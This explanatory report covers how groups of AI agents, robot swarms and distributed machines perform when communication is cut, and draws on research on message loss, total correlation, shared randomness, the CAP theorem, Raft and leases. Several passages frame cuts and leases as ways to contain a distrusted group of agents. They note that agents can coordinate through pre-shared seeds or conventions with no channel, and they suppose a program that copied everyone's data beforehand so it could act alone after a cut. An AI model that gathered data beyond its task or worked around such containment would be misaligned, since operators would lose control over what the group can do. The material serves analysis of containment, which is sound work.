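# How groups of AI agents perform when communication between them is cut

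## What it means to cut communication in a group of agents

An agent is a program or robot that repeatedly observes, decides and acts to carry out a task. A group is several agents working in the same setting, whether or not they share a goal. Most groups have channels between their members, meaning any way for one agent's output to reach another, such as a radio link, a chat message, or a shared file or database. Cutting communication means closing some or all of these channels while the agents keep running.

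Communication between agents is often cut by accident, when a robot drives out of radio range or a server goes down. An operator who distrusts a group might also separate its members deliberately to limit what they can do. In both cases, an assessment of how much the agents can still do depends on how the channel fails and, more than one might expect, on what the damaged group is compared with.

### Three kinds of group

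Evidence comes from three sorts of group, which differ a good deal in how much they need to talk.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the version in which each agent chooses its actions from its own observations and all the agents share one reward at each step. In the most common approach, the algorithm may use any information during training, including the other agents' policies and facts hidden from the agents, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. Many trained groups therefore never exchange messages once they are running. Others learn to communicate, with messages treated as another kind of action.

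A robot swarm is a large number of fairly simple robots that follow local rules, on the model of ants or fish. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (2026), no central controller gives orders, each robot responds to its neighbours and surroundings, and the loss of a few robots does little harm because others can fill in. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, contrast this with centrally planned robot groups, such as warehouse systems in which one planner routes hundreds of machines. Centrally planned groups are more efficient while their communication links work, but they are brittle when those links fail.

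The newest kind of agent is built on a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. A developer turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) does this in a survival game. At every step, the software gives the model a prompt containing the agent's last eight observations and actions, the other agents' messages, the agent's private notes and the available moves. The model replies with one move, and may add a message to everyone and a note to itself. Nobody trained these agents as a group; they rely on ordinary language. Messages are part of the next prompt's text, so a missing message makes that prompt a little shorter.

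### How a channel fails

Message loss means that some messages fail to arrive while the channel stays open. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) simulates it by dropping each message with a fixed probability, up to 80%. An agent waiting for a message can't tell from silence whether the network dropped it or nobody sent it. The agent can act on the last message it received, ask again, or wait for a timer to run out.

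A delayed message still arrives, but it describes a situation that has passed. In Bansal and Gangwani's simulation, a half-second delay leaves agents working from information 10 to 15 decisions old. More delay may not always be worse, though. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), two language-model agents play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate. As the delay grew, mutual cooperation fell and then recovered. That experiment ran only ten trials per setting and measured cooperation rather than skill.

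Reduced capacity means that the channel works but carries less, so the sender has to leave something out. The receiving agent may get a message on time and still learn nothing from it. In an example from Chu and Shen's *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each sends only its estimate of the chance that the two match, both send 50% whatever they have seen, and neither learns anything. If they send the connector types instead, both can tell whether the customer got the right one.

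Probabilities are not always a poor summary. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a puzzle in which they are enough and bare recommendations are not. Three hidden values b₁, b₂ and b₃, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, set the probability that "yes" is the right answer:

p = 0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃

The first agent knows b₁ and b₃, and the second knows b₂. Suppose they take turns and may send only the answer they currently favour. The first agent cannot work out the last two terms without b₂, so it names the answer that b₁ points to. The second agent infers b₁ from this and computes 0.5 + b₁(0.20 + 0.15·b₂). Since 0.20 is larger than 0.15, the result is always on the side of one half that b₁ points to, so the second agent repeats the answer it received. The first agent then does the same, and further rounds change nothing.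 In a quarter of cases (b₂ = −1, b₃ = +1), the pair settles on the less likely answer. If they sent probabilities instead, the second agent's message would reveal b₂, and the first agent's next message would be exactly right.

A partition splits the group into parts that can communicate within themselves but not with each other. Zhou and Hunt describe robots that go underground or behind terrain, out of reach of the central node. In their proposed design, the cut-off robots coordinate among themselves, then reconcile their records with the central node once they are back in range. An agent in a partitioned group gets prompt replies from some members and none from others. As in distributed databases, it cannot tell whether the silent members have crashed or are still making decisions of their own.

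A full cut removes every intended channel, so each agent works alone, and an agent waiting to hear from another never does. Unintended channels can remain. Amato points out that an agent's actions can inform anyone who observes them.

The receiving agent usually cannot tell which of these has happened. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into groups of language-model agents doing web, office and programming tasks. The same fixed network delay appeared as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in the other 41.7%. Lost packets and temporary partitions also caused timeouts, so an agent cannot tell from a timeout alone whether waiting longer would help. A partly delivered message can be harder to notice than a missing one. Among failed runs with complete records, 76.2% of those with a partly delivered message had continued with no sign of trouble.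 None did so when the final handover of evidence never arrived.

### Compared with what?

The obvious measure of damage is the retained share, which is the group's score after a cut divided by its score before it. In Bansal and Gangwani's navigation task, four agents on a grid depend on a coordinator's messages to learn where to go. They reach 96.7% of their targets over a clean channel and 10.0% when 80% of messages are lost, so the retained share is about 10%. The paper reports one minus the retained share as the "normalized performance drop".

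The ratio needs a score with a sensible zero. In one task in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), the average reward of a group trained with full messaging falls from −138.7 to −191.9 under the heaviest message loss. Dividing the second number by the first would suggest that the group kept 138% of its ability, even though it performed worse.

A group can retain a high share of its performance when communication is cut and still perform poorly. Bansal and Gangwani also ran agents that never communicate. These agents lose nothing when the channel fails, so they rank as the most robust, but they reach only 3.6% of their targets.

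A study also needs a no-message baseline, which is the score of a group designed or trained to work without messages. A group that loses its messages midway differs because its plans may assume replies that will never come. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) describes a no-message design, meant to keep robots from colliding when they exchange nothing. The baseline group should be a serious attempt to perform well without messages. Bansal and Gangwani's silent agents walk at random because nothing tells them their targets, so their score of 3.6% is little evidence of what a good silent design could do.

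Published baselines can also be odd. On a game of tag in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors*, the group trained with full messaging drops from 75.9 to 1.5 under the heaviest message loss, while agents that never used messages score 71.2. I would not rely on this comparison as evidence that the first group depends on messages, because the silent agents score only 5.2 when the channel is clear, and a channel they do not use should make no difference to them. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, and the spread of the scores is about as large as the averages.

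The third comparison is with the solo ceiling, the score of one agent that holds all the information the group holds between its members. Amato gives the theory behind it. If hᵢ is everything agent i has seen and done so far, then without messages agent i's action can depend only on hᵢ. With instant, free and perfect messages, every agent can send its observations to all the others at each step, so each action can depend on the whole list (h₁, …, hₙ). Mathematically, such a group is equivalent to a single agent that chooses every member's action. The group can still follow any plan that uses only each agent's own hᵢ, so the best plan with perfect messages can never score below the best plan without them.

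Real agents often miss the best plan, so researchers measure the ceiling directly. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) give two agents copies of a maze with different cells hidden, then give both copies to one agent. The lone agent still has to piece the maps together, so the comparison isolates how much performance is lost by doing this through conversation. The lone agent's performance is a ceiling only on the use of information, and doesn't account for the advantage of working in parallel, as when four robots search four rooms at once.

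The three comparisons can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Four programs have to match 100 invoices to their delivery notes. Each program holds a quarter of the papers, so many pairs are split between two programs. When the programs can exchange messages, they match 80 pairs. After all communication is cut, they match 32, because each program can match only the pairs it holds in full and wastes time waiting for replies. A group designed to work without messages, given the same papers, matches 35. A single program with all the papers matches 90.

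| Comparison | Pairs matched | The cut group's 32 as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same group before the cut | 80 | 40% |
| Group built without messages | 35 | 91% |
| One agent with all the papers | 90 | 36% |

The group looks badly damaged in the first row and almost unharmed in the second, and both figures are correct. Of the 48 pairs lost, 45 are lost because the agents have no messages (80 − 35) and 3 because they had relied on having them (35 − 32). If the silent design could match 72 pairs instead, the retained share would still be 40%, but only 8 of the lost pairs would be due to the lack of messages. The other 40 would be due to poor preparation, and a redesign could recover them.

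The figure also depends on when communication is cut. If the cut comes halfway through the batch, the group has already matched 40 pairs and matches another 16 afterward, for a total of 56, or 70% of its usual score.

A real experiment shows much the same spread. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) split the facts needed for a decision among several agents. The facts given to every agent pointed to a wrong answer. On three such tasks, agents running GPT-4.1 chose correctly 0.8% of the time before any discussion and 23.3% afterwards. If we treat the answers before discussion as the result of a full cut, the retained share is about 3%. But single agents with all the facts scored 73.3%, so groups that could communicate still reached less than a third of that score. The retained share is so small partly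 because the tasks were designed so that an agent without the others' facts would choose wrongly.

The measured effect of cutting communication depends as much on the choice of score as on the choice of comparison. When Tessera and colleagues removed messages from agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agents' score on tasks needing joint action fell from 17.5% to 5.3% of the maximum, so they kept 30% of their original score. On the game's ordinary tasks, their score fell from 13.8% to 11.6%, and they kept 84%.

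Whether a cut is enough to contain a group, meaning to limit what it can do or affect while it runs, depends on how much ability the group has left, not on how much it lost. The invoice programs still match 32 pairs after the cut, so the cut prevents a harm that requires 50 matches but not one that requires a single match. A program that had copied everyone's papers beforehand could match 90 pairs on its own, more than the whole group matched with its channels open.

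## When losing messages costs a team anything

Suppose that two agents each hold a random bit, a 0 or a 1, that the other cannot see. If each agent only has to report its own bit, both succeed every time without messages. If they must jointly report whether their bits differ, one agent can send its bit and the other can then answer correctly every time. Without that message, their answer is right half the time whatever they do, because the unseen bit is as likely to match as to differ. Cutting all communication therefore leaves accuracy at 100% in the reporting task but lowers it from 100% to 50% in the comparison task, although the agents hold the same information in both.

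Agents can also need to talk when neither has any private information. Two agents that must take the same branch at a fork in the road have nothing to tell each other about the world, but they can still take different branches if they choose separately. How much their performance drops when communication is cut depends on how they had been choosing.

### Measuring how much agents depend on each other

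Information theory starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. Total correlation is the sum of the agents' separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

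C = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

If the agents behave independently, their separate entropies add up to the joint entropy and C is zero. If one agent's behaviour gives information about another's, the joint entropy is smaller than the sum and C is positive.

Two plans for the fork work perfectly while the agents can talk. In the first, one agent flips a coin each time and tells the other the result. Each agent goes left half the time, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair has only two possible outcomes, both left or both right, so the joint entropy is also 1 bit, and the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. In the second plan, both agents always go left, so every entropy is 0, and so is the total correlation. When communication fails, agents using the first plan must each flip their own coin and end up on the same branch only half the time, while agents using the second plan are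 unaffected.

So total correlation is a property of the plan, and a group can sometimes lower it by changing plans, but not in the comparison task. Suppose one agent answers after receiving the other's bit. The answering agent's bit and answer together have an entropy of 2 bits, and the other agent's bit has an entropy of 1 bit. The joint entropy is 2 bits, because the two agents' bits determine the answer, so the total correlation is again 1 bit. Every plan that always gives the right answer has a total correlation of at least 1 bit, because anyone who knows the answering agent's bit and its correct answer can work out the other agent's bit.

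### Planning for silence

In *Planning Not to Talk*, Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022) developed a way to find plans that need little communication. In their model, each agent sees only its own position, and its movements depend only on its own actions. The group succeeds if it reaches a set of target positions without first entering a forbidden set, such as positions where agents collide. A joint plan assigns probabilities to the group's possible actions for every combination of positions. While communication works, the agents share their positions at each step and agree on one joint action.

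When the channel fails, each agent continues with simulated teammates, a procedure that the paper calls imaginary play:

1. The agent starts from each teammate's last known position and action, and draws a likely next position from a model of how actions lead to movements.
2. It combines these imagined positions with its own real one and draws a joint action from the joint plan.
3. It carries out its own part of that action and assumes that the teammates carry out theirs.
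4. It repeats this at every step. If communication returns, it replaces the imagined positions with the real ones.

Each agent makes its own random draws, so the imagined teammates gradually diverge from the real ones. At the fork, one agent may imagine both agents going left while the other imagines both going right.

If communication is missing from the start, each agent using imaginary play still takes every path with the same probability as it would with messages. Only the dependence between the agents' paths disappears. At the fork, "both left" and "both right" each had probability ½ with messages. Under imaginary play, all four combinations of left and right have probability ¼. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit here. In general, the divergence between the group's behaviour with full communication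 and its behaviour with none equals the plan's total correlation.

Karabag and colleagues then apply an inequality that limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions. If v is the chance of success with full communication, the chance of success under imaginary play is at least

v − √(1 − e^(−C))

with C in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats). The bound holds whenever the failure comes, and even if it depends on what the agents do, as when two robots lose contact by driving behind a hill. If communication instead fails independently at each step with probability q, qC replaces C in the formula.

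The guarantee is conservative. For agents that choose afresh at the fork, the guaranteed minimum success rate after a full cut is 29%, while the actual rate is 50%. With a 10% chance of communication failure, the guaranteed minimum is 74% and the actual rate is 95%. A plan's total correlation must be below about 0.015 bits to guarantee a loss of no more than ten percentage points. At 3 nats (4.3 bits), the guaranteed minimum is under 3% for a group that always succeeds with messages.

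A high total correlation also doesn't show that a cut will do harm, because it counts useful and useless dependence alike. If two robots always switch on lights of the same randomly chosen colour, they add to their total correlation, but losing the match does no harm if the colour doesn't matter to the task. The effect on performance depends on coupling, meaning how strongly, and how closely in time, one agent's useful action depends on another's.

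To find plans with little dependence, Karabag and colleagues have a computer search for the joint plan that maximises

(chance of success) − δ · (expected number of steps) − β · (total correlation)

where δ and β set how heavily length and dependence count. The exact entropy of a single agent's path has no convenient formula, so the search uses an upper bound on total correlation. Even then the problem has many local peaks. The algorithm replaces the awkward part of the formula with a straight-line approximation, solves the simpler problem, and repeats from the new solution, which leads to a good plan but not necessarily the best one. For two robots on a 25-cell grid with five actions each, the search has 15,625 variables. A third robot on the same grid would raise that to nearly two million.

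In the main experiment, two robots had to reach their targets through mountains with two narrow valleys, the upper one beside a lake. Each move had a 5% chance of going wrong. A baseline plan, designed on the assumption that the robots could communicate, had them take turns going through the lower valley. It succeeded 99% of the time with messages and 82% without. The low-dependence plan sent the robots through separate valleys and succeeded 97% of the time with or without messages.

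The baseline without messages is therefore 97%, set by the low-dependence plan. Of the 17 percentage points that the original plan lost, at least 15 were due to poor preparation and at most 2 to the lack of messages. Preparing for a cut lowered performance by 2 points when the channel worked. If each run has either full communication or none, preparing improves average performance once the chance of a cut is above about 12%.

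Occasional failures did little harm even to the baseline plan, whose success rate fell significantly only when communication failed on more than 40% of steps. This is probably because each successful exchange corrects the imagined positions. At a 40% failure rate, a run of failures lasts less than two steps on average.

In one test, three robots each had to cross to the opposite corner of a grid. Without messages, the baseline plan succeeded 17% of the time, and the low-dependence plan, in which all three robots moved counter-clockwise around the edge, succeeded 70% of the time. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much dependence the search removed in the two-robot case. The abstract gives the new plan's total correlation as one fifth of the baseline's, while the results section gives a reduction of three orders of magnitude. This discrepancy does not affect the success rates.

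Total correlation is less useful when only some of the channels fail, because it does not show which agents need to talk. Suppose three agents each choose 0 or 1. In one plan, the first two always match on a random choice and the third chooses independently. In another, all three choose at random, except that the number of 1s must be even. Both plans have a total correlation of 1 bit. If only two agents may talk at a time, the matching plan still works, but the even-number plan fails half the time. *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions* (Soudijani and Dimitrova, 2025) addresses this by choosing the agents' actions together with a rule for who talks when. The search penalises a plan only for the information it needs beyond what the rule allows.

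### Replacing a message with a shared seed

The agents at the fork could keep choosing at random after a cut if they had stored the same seed before separating. A seed is a number from which a program generates a long, random-looking sequence. At the tenth fork, both agents look up the tenth entry and go the same way. The total correlation of their behaviour is still 1 bit per fork, but the cut doesn't reduce their performance. The bound above doesn't account for this, because in imaginary play every agent makes its own random draws.

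*Coordination Capacity* (2009) shows that agents that cannot communicate at all can still produce any joint pattern of random actions if they share enough randomness, and it calculates how much they need. Three such agents need roughly 3 log₂ 3, or 4.8, shared random bits each time they are assigned random tasks from a long list.

A seed is only necessary if the choices have to look random. Two agents that only need to use each branch equally often can agree to alternate between left and right. Information theorists call this weaker aim empirical coordination, which requires only that the long-run frequencies be correct. In strong coordination, an observer must not be able to tell the sequence of actions from a truly random one, which is useful against an opponent trying to predict the agents. According to *Coordination Through Shared Randomness* (2019), common randomness can greatly reduce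 the communication needed for strong coordination but does not reduce it for empirical coordination.

No seed helps with the comparison task. For any given seed, the answering agent follows a fixed rule based on its own bit. The other agent's bit is still a fair coin flip, so every such rule is right half the time, and so is any random mixture of them. Agents can use a seed to agree in advance on what to do, but not to share what one of them learns later. They can also match their choices without a seed, by following a convention or because they run the same model.

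### What a message has to contain

If agents do hold private information, how much a lost message hurts performance depends on how much useful information it carried. Chu and Shen measured this with language models on artificial tasks. They generated every case from known probabilities, so they could calculate the exact correct forecast from any set of evidence and compare the models' answers with it. They scored forecasts by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A 50% forecast scores 0.693 nats, and a confident correct one scores close to zero.

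In the monitoring task, three agents judge whether a machine is faulty. Each has a private sensor reading that is right 70% of the time, and all of them see the same inspection result. Exchanging probabilities is enough if the group counts the shared inspection only once. Suppose the inspection is right 75% of the time, and both it and two of the three sensors indicate a fault. The agents' odds of a fault are then 7, 7 and 9/7. Multiplying these gives odds of 63, or a 98% chance, but counts the inspection three times. Dividing twice by the inspection's odds of 3 gives odds of 7, or the correct 87.5% chance. Over all cases with this inspection, the correction reduced the loss from 0.638 to 0.398 nats.

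In the compatibility task, one agent knows what a customer ordered and another knows what the supplier sent. The two are compatible if the connector matches and the capacity and temperature rating are sufficient. A final model judged all 60 test cases correctly when the agents sent these facts, but the combined forecast was right in only 44 when they sent just probabilities. A program that always answered "no" would do about as well, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible. Both main models, two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so the errors came from sending probabilities instead of the facts.

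The loss from sending probabilities instead of facts is the information about the right answer that the facts contain and the probabilities do not, so it can be calculated in advance. In the simple connector example, where both agents always report 50%, the loss is the full 0.693 nats. The reports carry no information about the answer, so losing them would not hurt the team's performance. Chu and Shen tested the prediction with two agents that each held a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a code. As in the comparison task, the code bits gave a clue only when combined. The more reliable the clue, the more the agents should lose by sending only probabilities.

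| How often the clue is wrong | Predicted loss (nats) | Measured loss, larger Qwen model (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 30% | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 10% | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| 2% | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| 0% | 0.541 | 0.541 |

The prediction was within 0.020 nats in all nine settings tested, including four not in the table. It was much less accurate for the smaller model, which made mistakes of its own. Even with all the facts, that model gave 19 invalid answers in 288 cases. When those answers were penalized, the group appeared to do better in six of the nine settings when it sent less information.

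A group can also lose messages in only one direction, and the lookup task gives an idea of how much this hurts performance. One agent has a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each error code, and another knows which code has come up. If the second agent can ask about the code, a 64-entry manual requires 6 bits for the question and 1 for the reply. If it can't, the first agent has to send enough of the manual to answer any question. With messages limited to 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), groups that could ask first answered all 100 cases correctly, while groups that sent as many entries as would fit answered 74 correctly.

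That disadvantage came from a wasteful format. When a program packed the yes-or-no entries into a compact code, the whole manual fitted into the message, and groups that could not ask questions answered all 50 sampled cases correctly. With 1,024 entries, the whole manual fitted into a 256-token message, but the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 when it was allowed to reason for longer, so the message contained enough information.

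Being able to communicate also doesn't help if agents leave out necessary information. Google's small Gemma model failed to pass on the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and its groups scored 35 out of 50 when they could ask first, slightly below the 37 they scored when they could not. In the compatibility task, the larger Qwen model made seven errors when its agents took turns choosing facts under a tight limit, and in all seven the messages lacked a necessary fact. The measured effect of cutting communication can therefore be small because the group was already communicating badly.

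### The most that messages can achieve

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove that a network of agents, however good their messages, cannot make better decisions than one ideal decision-maker with the same information. In the argument in the previous section, Amato compared the best plan with perfect messages to the best plan without them. Their proof also covers messages that are short, garbled or badly chosen.

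Let E be everything that the agents learn from outside the network, Y the unknown truth, and A the network's final action, with a loss that depends on A and Y. The messages and the final action are all products of E and perhaps some random draws. Once E is known, A therefore contains no further information about Y. For any particular value of E, each possible action has some expected loss. The network's expected loss is an average of these, weighted by how often it takes each action, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. The ideal decision-maker always picks the action with the smallest expected loss. Averaging over all values of E gives

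expected loss of the network ≥ expected loss of the ideal decision-maker

The proof assumes that messages flow through a finite network without loops. A conversation with a fixed number of rounds also fits if each agent counts as a new stage in each round. The proof also assumes that the single decision-maker sees everything that any agent sees, including the results of searches and other tools, and that the agents' random draws contain no hidden information about the truth. Finally, it assumes that the loss has an upper limit, but according to the paper this is for simplicity and can be relaxed.

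The most important assumption in practice is that the single decision-maker is ideal, meaning it calculates the best action from all the evidence without error and without using any time or compute. Real language models overlook things in long documents and make reasoning mistakes, so a real group may well beat a real single agent by dividing up the reading or checking one another's work. The theorem is a theoretical version of the solo ceiling, and both leave out the advantage of working in parallel. A measured solo ceiling can be lower than the theoretical one.

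Ao and colleagues also calculate what a group loses when its last agent sees a message instead of the original evidence. Under log loss, this loss equals the information about the truth that is in the evidence but not in the message, the same quantity Chu and Shen measured. In a chain of agents, the losses at each handover add up, and no later agent can recover what an earlier one left out unless it has another source.

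The experiment used 200 four-option exam questions and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is now dated. Alone, the model answered 90.7% correctly. In the relays, only the first agent saw the question, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. Accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five. Guessing would score 25% on average, so losing every message would not have lowered the five-agent relay's accuracy. The design was harsh, because the first agent in the three-agent relay was told to analyse the question without answering it. On a subset of 50 questions, a three-agent relay that passed on a probability for each option scored 75.2%, against 58.1% for one that passed on prose.

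## What network partitions do to distributed computer systems

The results so far concern how well a group does on average. A bank that keeps copies of its accounts on several machines needs a guarantee, because the copies must never contradict each other, even while part of the network is down. Computer scientists have proved which guarantees of this sort can hold during a partition. The proofs apply to any program, including one that uses a language model, although AI agents can often manage without a guarantee.

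### The CAP theorem

In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch proved this two years later in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, and the result is now called the CAP theorem. It concerns a minimal service, a single stored value that users can read or overwrite through any machine.

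Consistency means that the service appears to users as a single machine that handles one request at a time, so a read that starts after a write has finished must return the new value. Availability means that every working machine eventually answers every request it receives. Partition tolerance means that both properties hold even if the network loses any number of messages. According to the CAP theorem, no algorithm can guarantee all three.

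The argument involves two machines, A and B, which both store the value 0. The network loses every message between them. A user writes 1 through A, which has to confirm the write without hearing from B because the service must always be available. Later, another user reads through B, which also has to answer. B has received nothing from A, so its situation is the same as if nobody had written anything, when the only correct answer would be 0. B therefore answers 0, which is wrong because the write finished before the read began. The same argument works for a larger network if A and B stand for two groups of machines.

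Clocks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Without a clock, a machine cannot distinguish a lost message from a late one. Gilbert and Lynch show that an always-available service without clocks cannot guarantee consistency even in runs where every message arrives. If the machines have clocks and there is a known limit on how long a message can take, a machine can wait for the longest possible round trip plus processing time, then treat a missing reply as a sign that a message was lost. The service can then be consistent whenever the network works and give out-of-date answers only when messages are lost.

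During a partition, the designer still has to choose between machines that may refuse to answer and machines that may answer wrongly.

### Majority voting

Most systems that keep important records are designed to refuse requests they can't process safely during a partition. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a method for keeping identical logs of commands on several machines, typically five. One machine, the leader, adds each new command to its log and sends copies to the others. Once a majority of the full cluster has stored the command, the leader commits it, which means carrying it out and confirming it to the user.

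The leader also sends regular signals called heartbeats. If another machine receives none for a randomly chosen time, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds, it starts an election. Each election begins a new numbered term, and each machine votes at most once per term. A candidate in a cluster of five needs three votes, even if it can reach only one other machine.

Suppose that machine 1 is the leader in term 4 when the network separates machines 1 and 2 from machines 3, 4 and 5.

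- **The side with two machines.** Machine 1 still acts as leader and adds users' commands to its log, but it can make only two copies of each. It commits nothing, so the users get no confirmation.
- **The side with three machines.** The heartbeats stop, and machine 3, say, calls an election for term 5. It wins all three votes and starts committing new commands. The cluster now has two leaders, but only one of them can change anything.
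- **After reconnection.** Machine 1 receives a message from term 5 and steps down. Machine 3 finds the last point at which the logs agree and replaces everything after it in the logs of machines 1 and 2. The commands that machine 1 never confirmed disappear, and users have to send them again.

If the old leader is among the three machines, it remains leader. The other two keep starting elections they cannot win, and each attempt raises their term number. When the network recovers, the higher number forces the leader to step down, and the cluster has to hold another election. The two returning machines cannot win it if the others committed anything during the partition, because a machine does not vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own.

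The design works because any two majorities of the five machines share at least one member. A split into two, two and one leaves no majority, so all changes stop even though all five machines are running normally. How much the system can still do therefore depends on the sizes of the groups. Users who can reach a group of three lose almost nothing, while those who can reach only two machines can't make any changes.

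### Tasks that need no coordination

Voting makes machines wait for each other even when the network is healthy. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain which tasks can do without it. A program P is monotonic if extra input never removes anything from its output:

if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)

Under the CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", a program has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Consistency here means the final output is the same whatever order the messages arrive in. This is a looser requirement than the one in the CAP theorem, because answers don't have to be up to date at every moment.

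Hellerstein and Alvaro compare two routine database jobs, finding deadlocks and finding garbage. A deadlock is a loop of programs that are all waiting for each other. Once a machine has found one, information from other machines cannot change that finding. Garbage is stored objects that nothing refers to any more. A machine that knows of no reference to an object cannot safely delete it, because another machine may hold one. It first has to coordinate with the other machines to check that it knows about every reference.

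The same difference separates two ways a group of agents might use a shared list. Suppose two agents are looking for faults in a program when they lose contact. One finds faults 1 and 2, and the other finds faults 2 and 3. When they reconnect, the combined list is 1, 2 and 3, whichever report arrives first. They have duplicated some work on fault 2, but neither has to retract a finding.

Now suppose each repair job must go to exactly one agent. "Nobody has claimed job 7" is a conclusion from missing information, like the conclusion that an object is garbage. If both agents claim the job during the split, one has to withdraw later, perhaps after finishing the work. They can avoid this by agreeing, while the channel still works, that one takes the odd-numbered jobs and the other the even ones. But if the first agent crashes during the split, the second has no way to know and so cannot safely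 take over the odd jobs.

Under the theorem, monotonic tasks may still need messages. In the standard proof, by Ameloot and colleagues, a message counts as coordination only if the program needs it however the data are distributed, even when one machine holds all of them. For example, a machine that holds every reference must still check whether the others have more. Messages that only carry data don't count as coordination, but a full cut stops them too. After a cut, each part of a group doing a monotonic task can keep working, and all its conclusions will still hold when the parts rejoin, though its list may be incomplete until then.

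*A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) gives another proof of the theorem, based on a compact model of distributed computing. However, *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that the "only if" half can fail when machines work in synchronised rounds and broadcast to everyone, probably because the end of a round already signals to each machine that it has received everything. *Complete CALM* (2026) points out a practical limitation of earlier CALM results, which establish that a non-monotonic program needs coordination somewhere but don't establish where it belongs or what it must accomplish.

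### Data that merges and permissions that expire

Programmers can build monotonic behaviour into the data itself. A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a data structure whose copies can change separately and still reach the same result, whatever order they are merged in. The pooled list of faults is a simple example.

Merging copies of a counter takes slightly more care. Suppose two shops share a count of sales, and one has sold 5 items and the other 3. If they store only the total of 8 and lose contact, their later totals won't show which new sales each copy includes. If they store the pair (5, 3), each shop raises only its own number. After 2 more sales in one shop and 4 in the other, their copies read (7, 3) and (5, 7). The merge takes the larger number in each position, which gives (7, 7), or 14 sales.

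Monotonic programs cannot withdraw anything, so they cannot delete an item directly. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe how Amazon's shopping cart handled deletion by keeping two lists that only grow, one of additions and one of removals. Checkout was harder, because additions arriving after the checkout were lost. A later design attaches to the checkout a list of all the customer's earlier changes, and each machine waits until it has received them.

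Merging makes the copies agree, but the result may still be unacceptable. If a shop has one item left and both halves of its partitioned system sell it, the merged record will correctly show two sales. Hellerstein and Alvaro note that retailers often accept this risk and apologise with a coupon.

A lease handles the opposite problem, in which a machine ought to stop but can't be reached. The controller grants a worker permission to do something for a fixed time, say 60 seconds, and the worker has to renew the permission or stop. The worker starts its timer when it requests the lease, slightly before the controller grants the lease and starts its own. If the link then fails, the worker stops before the controller's timer runs out, and the controller can then safely give the job to another machine.

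The two clocks have to run at the same rate, though they don't have to show the same time. Gilbert and Lynch assume the same in their version with clocks. If the worker's clock might run 1% slow, its 60 seconds could last 60.6, so the controller should wait about a second longer. It is harder to handle a worker that checks its lease, freezes for a minute and then acts as if no time had passed. To guard against this, the controller can number the leases, and the storage system can reject any request with a lower number than the highest it has received. Raft machines reject messages from old terms in the same way. Raft's heartbeats are not leases, however, because a cut-off leader goes on acting as leader until it receives a message from a newer term. Only the lack of a majority keeps it from committing anything.

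Short leases stop a cut-off worker sooner, but they also stop healthy workers during brief faults. Leases could also be a safety measure for AI agents, provided the agents cannot alter the timer or work around it.

### What carries over to AI agents

The CAP argument applies however intelligent the machines are. Even if machine B ran the best language model in the world, it would have no evidence of the write. It could still guess, and if users change the value before only 10% of reads, B will be right 90% of the time by answering with the old value. Many tasks for AI agents don't need the guarantee that the theorem rules out.

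Agents can also duplicate each other's work. Suppose two halves of a group lose contact with 100 jobs open, and each half completes 10 chosen at random. On average, both halves will do one of the same jobs (10 × 10 ÷ 100 = 1), so together they finish 19 different jobs instead of 20. If the jobs are literature searches, the loss is trivial and neither half has good reason to stop, but a duplicated payment means someone is paid twice. The impossibility results matter most for actions that are hard to reverse.

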